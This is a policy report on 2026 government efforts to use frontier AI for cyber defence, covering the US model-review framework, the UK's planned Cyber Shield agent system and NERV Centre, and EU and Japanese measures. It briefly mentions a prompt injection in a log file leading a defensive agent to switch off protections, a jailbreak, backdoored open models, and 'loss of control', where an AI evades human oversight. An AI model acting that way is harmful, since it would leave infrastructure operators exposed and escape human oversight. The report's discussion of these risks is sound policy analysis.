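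Some of the contents have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the 30-day review the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of who did. These precautions matter because a thief who copied a model during the review would have it before most defenders. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

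The framework covers only closed models, which users cannot download. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it explicitly leaves open models alone after their release. It therefore does nothing to delay a powerful open model from a Chinese company. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the system relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about.

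On September 1, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies to enforce a records request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports the group's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which customers get the technology without oversight from Congress or the public. The framework was still unpublished as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

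Because of this secrecy, section 3 is weak on concreteness, even though it named leads and set a deadline that the administration met. Outsiders can confirm that a framework exists, but not that any hospital, bank or utility has received a model through it.

### Is it voluntary, or is it licensing?

The administration denies that it has created a licensing system, in which developers would need the government's permission to release a model. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet about the order, repeats the order's clause against mandatory licensing and adds that the administration is not "in the business of picking winners and losers". When Axios reported that the government had approved the release of GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies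 decide for themselves when to release their models.

The order's text supports the official, because it sets no penalty for a developer that declines the review. According to an article in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system this way, because the order does not rely on any statute and Congress has not passed a new one. OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026).

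The argument that this is licensing in practice is based on events in June. Anthropic turned down a request to pause its release, and the government then used export controls. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its own release, and OpenAI agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, treats the first case as an implicit threat behind every later request. Insurance Journal (2026) had reached a similar conclusion by June 15.

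CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported that future releases to early partners would need explicit government approval. One source said the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, would let the White House decide which companies could use new models. That would go well beyond the joint selection the order describes. The White House denied that it approves releases.

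Calling it licensing seems more accurate, at least for the largest American developers. According to GovConWire, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody needs approval. The best counterargument is that the controls on Anthropic were a one-time response to a jailbreak, imposed before the framework existed. There seems to be no public case of a developer refusing review under the August framework, so whether the review is voluntary in practice is still untested.

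The June action had a weak legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit. A foreigner with an account can potentially obtain sensitive technical information from a model, but the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as releasing the information. Commerce might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had withdrawn the rule that would have created the relevant category.

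Critics disagree about what should replace the present arrangement. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action the worst version of licensing, because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress worries that favoritism could, for example, give one political party's national committee early access to a model but not the other's. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order's main fault is that it is voluntary. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that Congress writes into law.

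A clear statute would also help defenders plan, because they would know in advance when access to a model would begin and what could end it. A security team that had planned its summer around Mythos 5 had the model for three days and then lost it without notice.

### Which defenders got early access?

#### Government agencies

The order gives federal agencies access first. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. In June 2026, Anthropic promised designated government partners wider early access to models that matter for national security and to those models' safeguards.

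Agencies can use this access for more than defense. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. Giving early access to an agency that mounts attacks protects American infrastructure only if the agency also passes on the vulnerabilities it finds.

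#### Infrastructure operators

Sources differ on who first regained access to Mythos 5. GovConWire describes American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, DW mentions a small group of cybersecurity firms, and Chatham House refers to big companies and agencies. The government has not published the names, so all three could be partly right. The list of about 20 companies that first received GPT-5.6 is not public either.

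None of these accounts mentions rural hospitals, community banks or local utilities, which section 2 of the order says should get help with security tools. Leaving them out of the first group is defensible, because a town's water department would probably get more protection from a patch written by the maker of its control system than from a powerful model that nobody there has time to use. But this holds only if the first group includes makers of old industrial equipment as well as large technology companies, and outsiders cannot check that.

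#### Allied countries

The June 12 directive did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it within days. The first trusted partners the government allowed back, on June 26, were all American. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad.

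The US has some reason to be cautious, because every additional organization with a model like Mythos 5 is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. American officials can also check a company in Ohio more easily than one abroad. But most countries run much of the same software. If a programmer in Germany maintains a program that American hospitals use, keeping the model from her leaves those hospitals exposed too.

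The think tank Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes does not prepare the US for a cross-border crisis, such as a financial crash, and weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need to deal with one. G7 members discussed a trusted-partners scheme for access to the most advanced models at their June summit. Chatham House expects a scheme limited to certain countries to increase fears of a security gap between those with access and those without.

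European governments have said less in public than the think tanks. When Axios asked about trusted-partner status in August, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not reply, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify. In October, Conner wrote that outsiders still could not tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

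#### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AISI has had better access than most foreign bodies. In April it tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. According to Anthropic's June 12 statement, AISI was also among the organizations that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. For the Zero Energy tests, AISI ran two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

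AISI depends on developers' goodwill for this, because British law does not require them to submit models. It also depends on the US government. As Anthropic described it, the June directive covered all foreign nationals, with no exception for allied governments, so on its face it applied to AISI's British staff. AISI still cooperated with the US in other areas, such as its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI in July. But RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access if they are to help developers find weaknesses such as jailbreaks.

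AISI uses its early access to measure what a model can do, and the NCSC can use the results to tell organizations how urgently to prepare, as it did after Zero Energy. But Britain's software makers and infrastructure operators also need the models to find and fix flaws in its hospitals and power stations before attackers do, and AISI's agreements with developers do not give them access.

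## What is the UK building?

The UK's main project is Cyber Shield, a planned national system of AI agents that would find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, repair them and respond to intruders. Some of the simpler parts already exist, but agents that can repair a live hospital or power network on their own do not. In October 2026 the government added a second project, the NERV Centre, to search for vulnerabilities across the economy. Neither project requires operators to do anything. A cyber bill would, but it was still in Parliament in October.

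### From a speech in April to a plan in July

On April 22, Security Minister Dan Jarvis asked AI companies to develop AI-powered national defenses jointly with the government. He argued that each side had something the other could not copy, since the government had decades of classified intelligence and the companies had engineers who could build quickly.

He did not explain why commercial security products would not be enough for critical infrastructure. One likely reason is that a commercial product mainly protects the customer who buys it, while a national system could use information from an attack on one hospital to protect all the others within minutes.

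On May 27, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, announced that the agency had developed a "blueprint" for an AI-driven national cyber defence system. It would protect energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services and be working within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. She gave few other details, according to The Stack's *GCHQ teases blueprint for agentic AI national cyber defense*.

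The NCSC published a fuller plan on July 7. Peter Haigh, the deputy chief technology officer, and a capability director who signed as "Harry G." wrote it, according to The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops*. They described what the agents would do and invited companies, universities and infrastructure operators to help build them. But they gave no timeline, as The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* noted, so GCHQ's five-year target still seems to be the only public one for the whole system.

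NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), a page in the agency's review of the year to August 2026, defines the program as an effort to build "agentic detection, analysis and response" and calls the result an "ecosystem". The word fits the July plan, in which many organizations would run their own agents instead of relying on one central machine.

### What the agents would do

Security specialists often test a network by having a red team attack it, with the owner's permission, while a blue team defends it. Cyber Shield would give both jobs to AI agents. The agents could work all year, whereas a water company may be able to afford a human red team for only a week or two.

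Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* sets out the six functions that the NCSC thinks the system needs:

1. The AI must be reliable and explainable. An operator has to trust an agent to make significant changes to a live system, and has to be able to find out afterwards why the agent made them.
2. The agents must be federated, which means that each organization runs its own but they can all work together. They need a secure way to identify and communicate with each other.
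3. They must find vulnerabilities and fix or contain them, at a scale that human teams could not manage.
4. They must share what they learn across organizations, so that an attack on one helps the rest to detect and contain the same attacker.
5. The system must scan the internet addresses of critical British organizations and combine the results, to show how exposed the country is as a whole.
6. It must be able to act nationally, for example by automatically blocking a web domain that criminals are known to use.

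#### An attack on a water company

Suppose a water company lets its engineers log in from home through an old remote-access program. A national scan shows that anyone on the internet can reach the program. The company's red agent then tests whether an attacker could get in, and finds that one could. Its blue agent looks for a patch, finds that the program's maker has gone out of business, and instead limits access to the engineers' laptops.

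If criminals get in first, the blue agent has to notice a login at an odd hour, work out which machines the intruder has reached and cut them off from the rest of the network. It also passes on the intruder's web domain and methods. Agents at other water companies search their own networks for the same signs, and the national system blocks the domain.

A human team could do all of this, but might not finish before the criminals reached the pumps. The fastest attack in AISI's Zero Energy tests took just over five hours.

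#### What exists already

The Record notes that automated scanning of British networks for weaknesses already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC has long offered public bodies a service that blocks known malicious domains, so the sixth function would partly extend that service.

The NCSC admitted in July that some of the functions would need "significant progress in research". The first function is probably the hardest. A model that writes a correct patch 95% of the time is very useful to a programmer who checks its work, but an operator could not let it patch a power station's systems unsupervised. IT Pro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describes a staged approach, in which AI first identifies vulnerabilities and threats, then starts to repair them automatically, and only later detects and contains break-ins across organizations.

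The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024, could help with this research. It brings GCHQ, the NCSC and AISI together with universities and companies to study how AI affects national security, including how attackers might subvert AI systems. Cyber Shield's agents would be attractive targets because they would have permission to change critical networks. A prompt injection hidden in a log file might cause a blue agent to switch off the defenses it was meant to run.

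### Who would give the agents permission?

Under the July plan, a system's owner authorizes the agents to change it. Computer Weekly reports that the agents would work within limits set by owners, government bodies or regulators, and would not necessarily need a person to step in.

A hospital might give this permission for each change as it comes up, which is safe but slow, especially overnight. Or it might approve whole categories of change in advance and let the agents make them. Cyber Shield can only work at the speed the NCSC wants if operators approve at least some changes in advance.

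A sensible rule would depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily staff could reverse it. Blocking a suspicious domain is easy to undo, but restarting the computer that controls a ventilator is not. The government has not yet published such a rule. The Treasury's October statement did not specify how far the new tools would act without human oversight, according to Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*.

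It is also unclear who would be in charge during a national emergency. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (2026) describes agents that run national operations under the control of individual organizations. Computer Weekly reports that they could run such operations either on behalf of the UK or under an organization's control. The difference would matter if the NCSC wanted every hospital to disconnect a certain device and one hospital refused because patients were using it. The NCSC would know more about the attacker but less about the hospital's patients. A published rule for resolving such disagreements would probably make operators more willing to join.

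Red agents need clear permission too, because breaking into a computer without authorization is a crime in the UK, even with good intentions. Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats* mentions the CyberUp Campaign, which wants to change the hacking laws and has proposed a framework to protect security professionals from prosecution. A company that tests its own network faces little legal risk, but if its agent follows a connection into a supplier's network, whoever runs the agent could be in legal trouble.

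### Who would build it?

The NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out to develop Cyber Shield with help from AI companies, security firms, universities and infrastructure operators. They planned to start with network defenders in government and critical sectors, test new tools where they would help soonest, and then move to products that companies could sell more widely.

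The last step is compatible with Jarvis's warning against relying on off-the-shelf products, because the government would help design the tools around the needs of critical infrastructure. Companies would then maintain and sell them. The NCSC would not have to run software on thousands of private networks, but a small water company would have another subscription to pay for.

Ministers have since announced £60 million for Cyber Shield, including a challenge fund for British companies working on AI and cybersecurity (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The government has so far committed only to scoping a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies could test security agents on infrastructure without having to meet every normal rule immediately. A sandbox would suit this technology well, since regulators and operators both have little experience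 of autonomous agents.

### The pilots on government systems

The best evidence that these efforts work comes from two pilots in which the government used frontier models to defend its own systems. By October 12, they had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities and detect possible threats, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government plans to extend the pilots.

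This is a real result, but the total alone shows little about how much safer the systems are. A thousand minor faults may matter less than one that exposes everybody's tax records. It is also unclear how many of the repairs people made and how many the AI made, which is the most important question for Cyber Shield. AI Minister Kanishka Narayan later told the BBC that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector, Stan reports. This figure and the earlier total could both be right if the larger one includes known vulnerabilities that nobody had fixed.

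Government departments are also an easier place to start than power stations, because an agent that breaks a departmental website causes only a few hours of inconvenience. But few of the pilots' lessons about safe repair will apply to drinking water treatment equipment.

### What is the NERV Centre?

The Treasury announced the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre on October 24 with £70 million. The centre would use AI tools to identify vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Based on that description, others would have to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

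Its name suggests a focus on exposure, meaning the weaknesses an attacker could reach. Days before the announcement, a set of flaws called PHP2Shell had forced government websites across Europe offline. When such flaws become public, someone has to work out which British organizations run the affected software, which of their machines an outsider can reach, and whom to call first. A center that could answer these questions within an hour would save a lot of time.

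NERV would therefore complement the American clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. If Gold Eagle helped repair a program that reads data from water pumps, NERV might find the British water companies that still had the old version.

Much about NERV is undecided or unannounced. In its short description, the Treasury does not name a lead agency, give an opening date, or say whether NERV would scan networks only from the outside or ask operators to let its tools in. An outside scan needs little cooperation but misses anything behind a firewall, including most of the old control equipment that worries the NCSC. An inside scan finds far more but can crash fragile industrial computers, so operators would want a say in when and how NERV ran one.

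NERV also overlaps with Cyber Shield, whose fifth function is national scanning. The government may intend NERV to perform that function, but it announced the two as separate items. If both scanned the same hospital, its staff would have to deal with two sets of alerts about the same problems. Like Gold Eagle, NERV would also collect information valuable to foreign spies, in this case a map of the weak points in British infrastructure.

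### The October 12 measures

The extension of the pilots was one of several measures that the Cabinet Office announced on October 12. Most of the others are commitments to examine something:

- The government will consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the rules around it, to protect essential services better from AI-related risks. These include loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight.
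- It will study how organizations could identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents.
- The NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to a major incident that involves AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies that governments normally plan for.

Near-miss reporting is the most promising of these ideas. Airlines have learned a lot from accidents that almost happened, and other hospitals could learn from one whose security agent nearly shut down the wrong system. But staff will only report near misses if they do not expect to be punished. The government also has yet to work out the details with Parliament, experts and operators.

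Narayan also promised in a speech that day to legislate "wherever necessary". *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) compares the present with the early industrial revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories. Those laws achieved little until 1833, when the government created inspectors to enforce them. The comparison applies well to cybersecurity, where a regulator needs people who can tell whether an operator's defenses work.

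### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill would update rules from 2018 that already require operators of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and healthcare, to manage the risks to their computer systems. As the government introduced it in November 2025, the bill would make several changes:

- Operators would have to notify their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and send a full report within 72 hours.
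- The rules would extend to large data centers and to managed service providers, the companies that run other organizations' IT. Regulators could also add suppliers whose failure would disrupt an essential service.
- The most serious breaches could bring fines of up to £17 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
- Ministers could direct an organization to take specific steps when national security is at risk, such as isolating a dangerous system.

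The power to issue directions would give ministers a legal way to make a reluctant operator disconnect a device, which could settle some of the disputes that Cyber Shield might cause. But it would be poorly suited to an attack that lasts only minutes.

The bill does not require anyone to use AI, and its general duty to manage risk sets no deadline for installing patches. Over the next few years, it could still do more for patching than Cyber Shield, because a finance director who turns down a request for new equipment would have to weigh the cost against a possible fine. When the government announced the October 12 measures, Cyber Minister Liz Lloyd described the bill as still in progress.

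### The pledge and the missing action plan

For companies in general, the government has relied on persuasion. Organizations that sign the voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge promise to take three actions, which a government press release from April, *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, lists:

1. They make cybersecurity a responsibility of the board.
2. They join the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which alerts organizations to possible threats to their networks.
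3. They require Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate in basic security, across their supply chains.

The pledge opened with 60 founding signatories on July 7, the same day as the NCSC's plan for Cyber Shield. Lloyd had written to more than 180 leading businesses about it in the spring, so at least two thirds of them had not signed by the launch. The third promise may do the most good because it reaches small suppliers that a minister's letter would not. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, called the three requests "modest" in SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026). He expected them to become legal requirements eventually, because governments often use voluntary pledges to establish norms before they regulate.

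Jarvis had promised that a National Cyber Action Plan would follow in the summer, with "concrete actions" for the government to take alongside businesses. Officials consulted more than 500 organizations about it. The plan was meant to cover the growing threat, the country's resilience and the growth of the British cybersecurity industry, and to include the pledge. The government had not published it by July 7, and it is unclear whether it has since. Several measures that might have belonged in the plan, including NERV and the extension of the pilots, came out separately in October.

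### How concrete are the British measures?

The table applies the concreteness yardstick to the main British measures.

| Measure | Lead | Deliverable | Date | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Shield | NCSC, with the science department | A national system of AI agents | Within five years of May 2026 | Plan published, money announced |
| NERV Centre | None named | A center that finds vulnerabilities with AI | None | Announced in October |
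| Extension of the AI pilots | None named | Wider use of frontier AI to defend government systems | None | First two pilots have produced results |
| Rules on AI incidents and near misses | None named | Possible changes to the bill | None | Under study |
| Cyber Resilience Pledge | Science department | A public list of signatories | Summer 2026 | Opened on July 7 with 60 signatories |
| National Cyber Action Plan | None named | A published plan | Summer 2026 | Unpublished on July 7, unclear since |
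| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Science department | New legal duties | None | In Parliament in October |

The pledge is the most concrete of these, but it requires the least. Cyber Shield has a lead and a target date, but no definition of when it is complete. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* describes the target as "up and running", which could mean a few agents on two government networks or a working system in every hospital. A first milestone would help, such as a date by which agents will be protecting one named sector.

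Even the lead department for Cyber Shield is less certain than it was in July. By October, the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had issued the AI minister's speech on cyber defense, and the Treasury had described Cyber Shield without saying which department would run it with the NCSC.

### The NCSC's forecast for 2028

In the autumn, the NCSC estimated that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology, at scale and across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's data and demands payment, could use such tools to attack dozens of hospitals at once.

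This forecast doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If anything, the forecast looks cautious. When the NCSC presented its Cyber Shield plan in July, it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a real system. By December, AI models were carrying out such attacks on AISI's simulated Zero Energy network.

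Cyber Shield might not be ready until 2031, three years after the attacks the NCSC expects. Until then, operators will have to depend mainly on ordinary security work, which many have neglected in favor of what the NCSC calls "tech on the cheap". In November, the agency argued that operators of critical infrastructure should use the help already available and invest much more (Woollacott, 2026, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*).

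That is good advice for a profitable energy company. But hospital trusts and local councils depend on the government for much of their budgets, so the Treasury is partly responsible if they underinvest.

### Are British organizations ready for Cyber Shield?

Many specialists welcomed Cyber Shield but doubted that organizations could use it. Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio argued that most organizations that run essential services still have old equipment, slow patching and little experience with AI, so their defenses will not really work at machine speed. He also expected public bodies to struggle to afford running AI on this scale.

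Kevin Marriott of Immersive, another security company, asked whether the results of a large vulnerability scan would lead to repairs or "simply disappear into the abyss". His question applies even more to NERV. If NERV reports 300 weaknesses to a council with two IT staff, the council will not be much safer unless somebody also helps it choose and fix the ten that matter.

Michael Jepson of CybaVerse thought the program might be addressing the wrong problem. In his experience, attackers usually get in through weak passwords, poorly enforced login checks and badly configured systems, which he did not think an AI agent would flag. The NCSC's evidence partly supports his view, since none of the AI-assisted attacks in the wave it reported in November used new weaknesses. But current models are quite good at finding this sort of mistake, as they did with the misconfigured router in the Zero Energy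 tests. A red agent could do the same for a hospital, which would make it worth having even if it did nothing else.

Pete Luban of AttackIQ thought information sharing was the biggest challenge, because companies and the government would have to trust each other with details of attacks. The American experience suggests that he is right to worry. All four critics work for companies that sell security products or services, so they may benefit from drawing attention to problems their employers can solve. But their doubts are consistent with the NCSC's own view that Cyber Shield "faces significant delivery challenges".

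The criticism became more political in November. *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reported that a House of Lords committee had condemned the government's preparations and that a survey had found MPs worried that the country was not ready for future threats. The following week, *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* (Galbraith, 2026) argued that the success of NERV and Cyber Shield would depend more on execution than on technology.

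The government's partial answer is a new NCSC center in Manchester that will train government cyber and AI specialists. But the people who run the machines at a water company will need training too, because they must decide what an AI agent may access.

### Can a "sovereign" shield run on American AI?

The NCSC calls Cyber Shield a "sovereign" capability but plans to build it with the leading AI companies. The strongest models come from American firms, and the US government has shown that it can cut off foreign users without warning. If a British hospital's agents had depended on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, they would have lost access to it for more than two weeks.

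AI companies' British offices offer little protection against this. In his April appeal, Jarvis mentioned that OpenAI had chosen the UK for its first permanent home outside the US and that Anthropic was making room for 800 employees there. But the June restrictions applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff.

Narayan says Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The government is putting more money into British AI companies and chip design, and the Cyber Shield challenge fund is for British firms. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that experts see the wider £1.1 billion plan as a shift from abstract policy to practical questions of national control.

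These investments could give the UK its own agents, scanning tools and secure communications between organizations. They are much too small to produce a British rival to the best American models, so Narayan was right to include the word "entirely". In the same October package, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide a new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using AI models.

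A more realistic goal is to make the models replaceable. If the agents could switch between suppliers, losing one company's model would be a nuisance rather than a national emergency, although an American order covering every US developer would still be a serious problem. To prepare for that, the government could keep an open-weight model running on computers in Britain, where no foreign government could turn it off. Such a model would be several months behind the best closed ones, but an agent built on it could still watch for strange logins and block domains. Some of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the NCSC would have to check one very carefully for backdoors before allowing its use at a power station.

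## What have the EU, Japan, Australia and Canada planned?

The EU has the most detailed plans of the four for defending with AI. Its July 2026 action plan covers access to the strongest models, testing, and AI-assisted repair. Australia's current plan treats AI mostly as a threat, and Canada's strategy leaves the details to later action plans. Japan's main project is a legal power to act against attackers' servers, whether or not the attackers use AI. All four have also passed laws that put duties on infrastructure operators, although Canada's was not yet in force in June.

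| | Main plan or law | Date | Lead body | Main change after April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI | July 7, 2026 | European Commission, with the EU's cyber agency, ENISA | The plan itself |
| Japan | Active cyber defense laws | May 16, 2025 | National Cybersecurity Office, with the police and military | Operations due to begin on October 1 |
| Australia | Horizon 2 Action Plan | June 2026 | Department of Home Affairs | The plan, and stricter rules for operators |
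| Canada | National Cyber Security Strategy | 2025 | Public Safety Canada | A new law on critical computer systems |

### The EU's cyber laws

The EU's member countries run their own cyber defenses. The EU adds laws that they have to apply and services that they can share.

The Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025 comes closest to a common defense. It lets three or more countries set up a cross-border hub that pools data on threats and uses tools such as AI to detect attacks. If a Belgian power company's machines began contacting an unfamiliar server, analysts at a hub could check whether Dutch machines were doing the same. AI would help because the machines make too many connections for people to compare by hand.

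The act also created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of trusted private security companies that governments can call on after a serious incident. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) encourages countries to convert some of this emergency help into preventive work, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, running automated test attacks and recommending patches. This seems a good use of the reserve, since a hospital gains more from fixing a vulnerability before an attack than from expert help afterward.

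The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on makers of software and connected devices. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. Most of the act's other duties, such as designing products securely and handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, apply from December 11, 2027.

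Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that an AI model has found unless someone has exploited it. Mandatory reports will probably increase as AI helps attackers exploit more of these flaws. The Commission wants ENISA to make sure that the reporting platform and the EU's own vulnerability database can handle the increase. Like Gold Eagle, the platform will be a target for spies, because it will hold details of unpatched flaws.

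In January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, which defines ENISA's job and provides for EU security certificates. The revision would strengthen ENISA, simplify certification and let the EU restrict risky suppliers in critical sectors. A stronger ENISA would matter for AI because the agency has a role in six of the nine main actions in the July action plan. The supplier restrictions could eventually matter too, if electricity companies came to depend on AI from a country that the EU distrusts.

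Unlike these laws, the AI Act applies to the companies that develop AI models. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk that criminals will use a model for cyberattacks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a model for testing, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or ask the developer to withdraw it. The US has no comparable federal law.

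### The EU's action plan on AI

The Commission's plan has nine key actions:

| Action | Who is responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| An EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including their cyber abilities | Commission | 2027 |
| A "blueprint" for access to models with advanced cyber abilities | Commission, with ENISA | End of 2026 |
| A secure platform for testing AI in cyber defense | ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 |
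| Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI safely in security work | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Better tools and practices for handling vulnerabilities | Commission, member countries, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| A pilot campaign to support critical open-source software | ENISA | End of 2026 |
| A "Grand Challenge" on AI-assisted repair | Commission, with the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre | End of 2026 |
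| Computing power for testing and running models on European machines | Commission and member countries | None |
| Training in AI tools for security staff | Commission, member countries and industry | End of 2026 |

All nine actions in the plan have somebody responsible and eight have a date, which makes them more concrete than the eight cyber actions in the 2025 US plan. Some deliverables are vague, however, so an agency could publish one page of guidance and claim to have started.

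#### Repairing flaws as fast as AI finds them

The Commission says AI's ability to find vulnerabilities is improving faster than its ability to repair them, which gives attackers a structural advantage. It adds that applying patches is a greater challenge than releasing them.

The Grand Challenge is meant to correct this. It would bring together security and AI companies, researchers, infrastructure operators and open-source developers to build an AI system that helps security teams with every stage of repair. They would test promising tools in realistic conditions before offering them across Europe. Such a tool could save a power company's staff many hours of working out which machines need a patch and what the patch might break, but they would still have to wait for a planned shutdown to install it.

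The open-source campaign could produce results sooner. ENISA will identify the open-source programs that matter most to critical infrastructure and match their developers with sponsors. Governments, operators or manufacturers could act as sponsors, providing skilled people, AI models or other tools. The Commission cites an industry report that found high-risk or critical open-source vulnerabilities in about 80% of the codebases in critical infrastructure industries.

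The campaign addresses the main gap in Gold Eagle, which ranks flaws but gives volunteer developers no one to help fix them. The campaign's weakness is that sponsorship is voluntary, so a bank might sponsor a program its business depends on while the software in old water pumps has no sponsor.

#### Testing and access

Public authorities and infrastructure operators will use the testing platform to try out AI on simulated networks, where a mistake cannot cut off anyone's electricity. They will have to bring their own access to a model and pay their own costs, which rules out most small utilities, although these may benefit indirectly from ENISA's guidance.

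The access blueprint will set out which European organizations should get the strongest models and how AI companies can provide them safely. It will also include measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access, as happened in June. But most of these companies are American, and the Commission says the blueprint will put no new obligations on them.

In *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that the plan offers mostly recommendations and exposes Europe's dependence on American technology. The criticism is fair for the blueprint but somewhat harsh on the plan as a whole. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law explains in *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges*, the plan rests on laws the EU had already adopted, which impose many duties. It is more worrying that some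 countries have been slow to apply them. The Commission asks members to write the NIS2 Directive, the main law on infrastructure operators, into national law and implement it "as a matter of urgency".

The Commission wants to reduce dependence in the long term by building European frontier models, which it expects to cost hundreds of billions of euros, much of it from private investors. In the meantime, it advises organizations to use the AI already available to them, including open models, to find vulnerabilities and detect attacks. This is sensible advice, because a hospital doesn't need the world's best model to find a server that hasn't been updated in years.

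### Japan's power to act against attackers' servers

On May 16, 2025, Japan's parliament approved the Cyber Response Capabilities Enhancement Act and a second act that changes related laws, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The article *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* lists four pillars:

- closer cooperation between the government and companies
- monitoring of communications data to detect threats
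- action against the sources of cyberattacks
- stronger government institutions for cybersecurity

None of the four plans is specifically about AI. Japan's laws are still relevant because they let the government stop some attacks without waiting for the victim to fix its own systems.

#### How the power works

Suppose that criminals have hijacked a server abroad and are using it to break into a Japanese railway's computers. The response might go like this:

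1. **Detection.** The railway has to report the breach. Officials can also analyze internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders. They look at metadata such as network addresses and traffic patterns, not at the content of messages, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*.
2. **Approval.** An independent panel has to authorize both the collection of data and any action against the server, as The Express Tribune's *Japan passes 'Active cyber defense' taking effect from 2027* describes.
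3. **Action.** Specially appointed police officers connect to the server and delete the criminals' program. The Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, handle more complex and organized attacks, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Japan passes cybersecurity law granting powers for preemptive defense*.

The government can act once it detects signs that a serious attack is coming.

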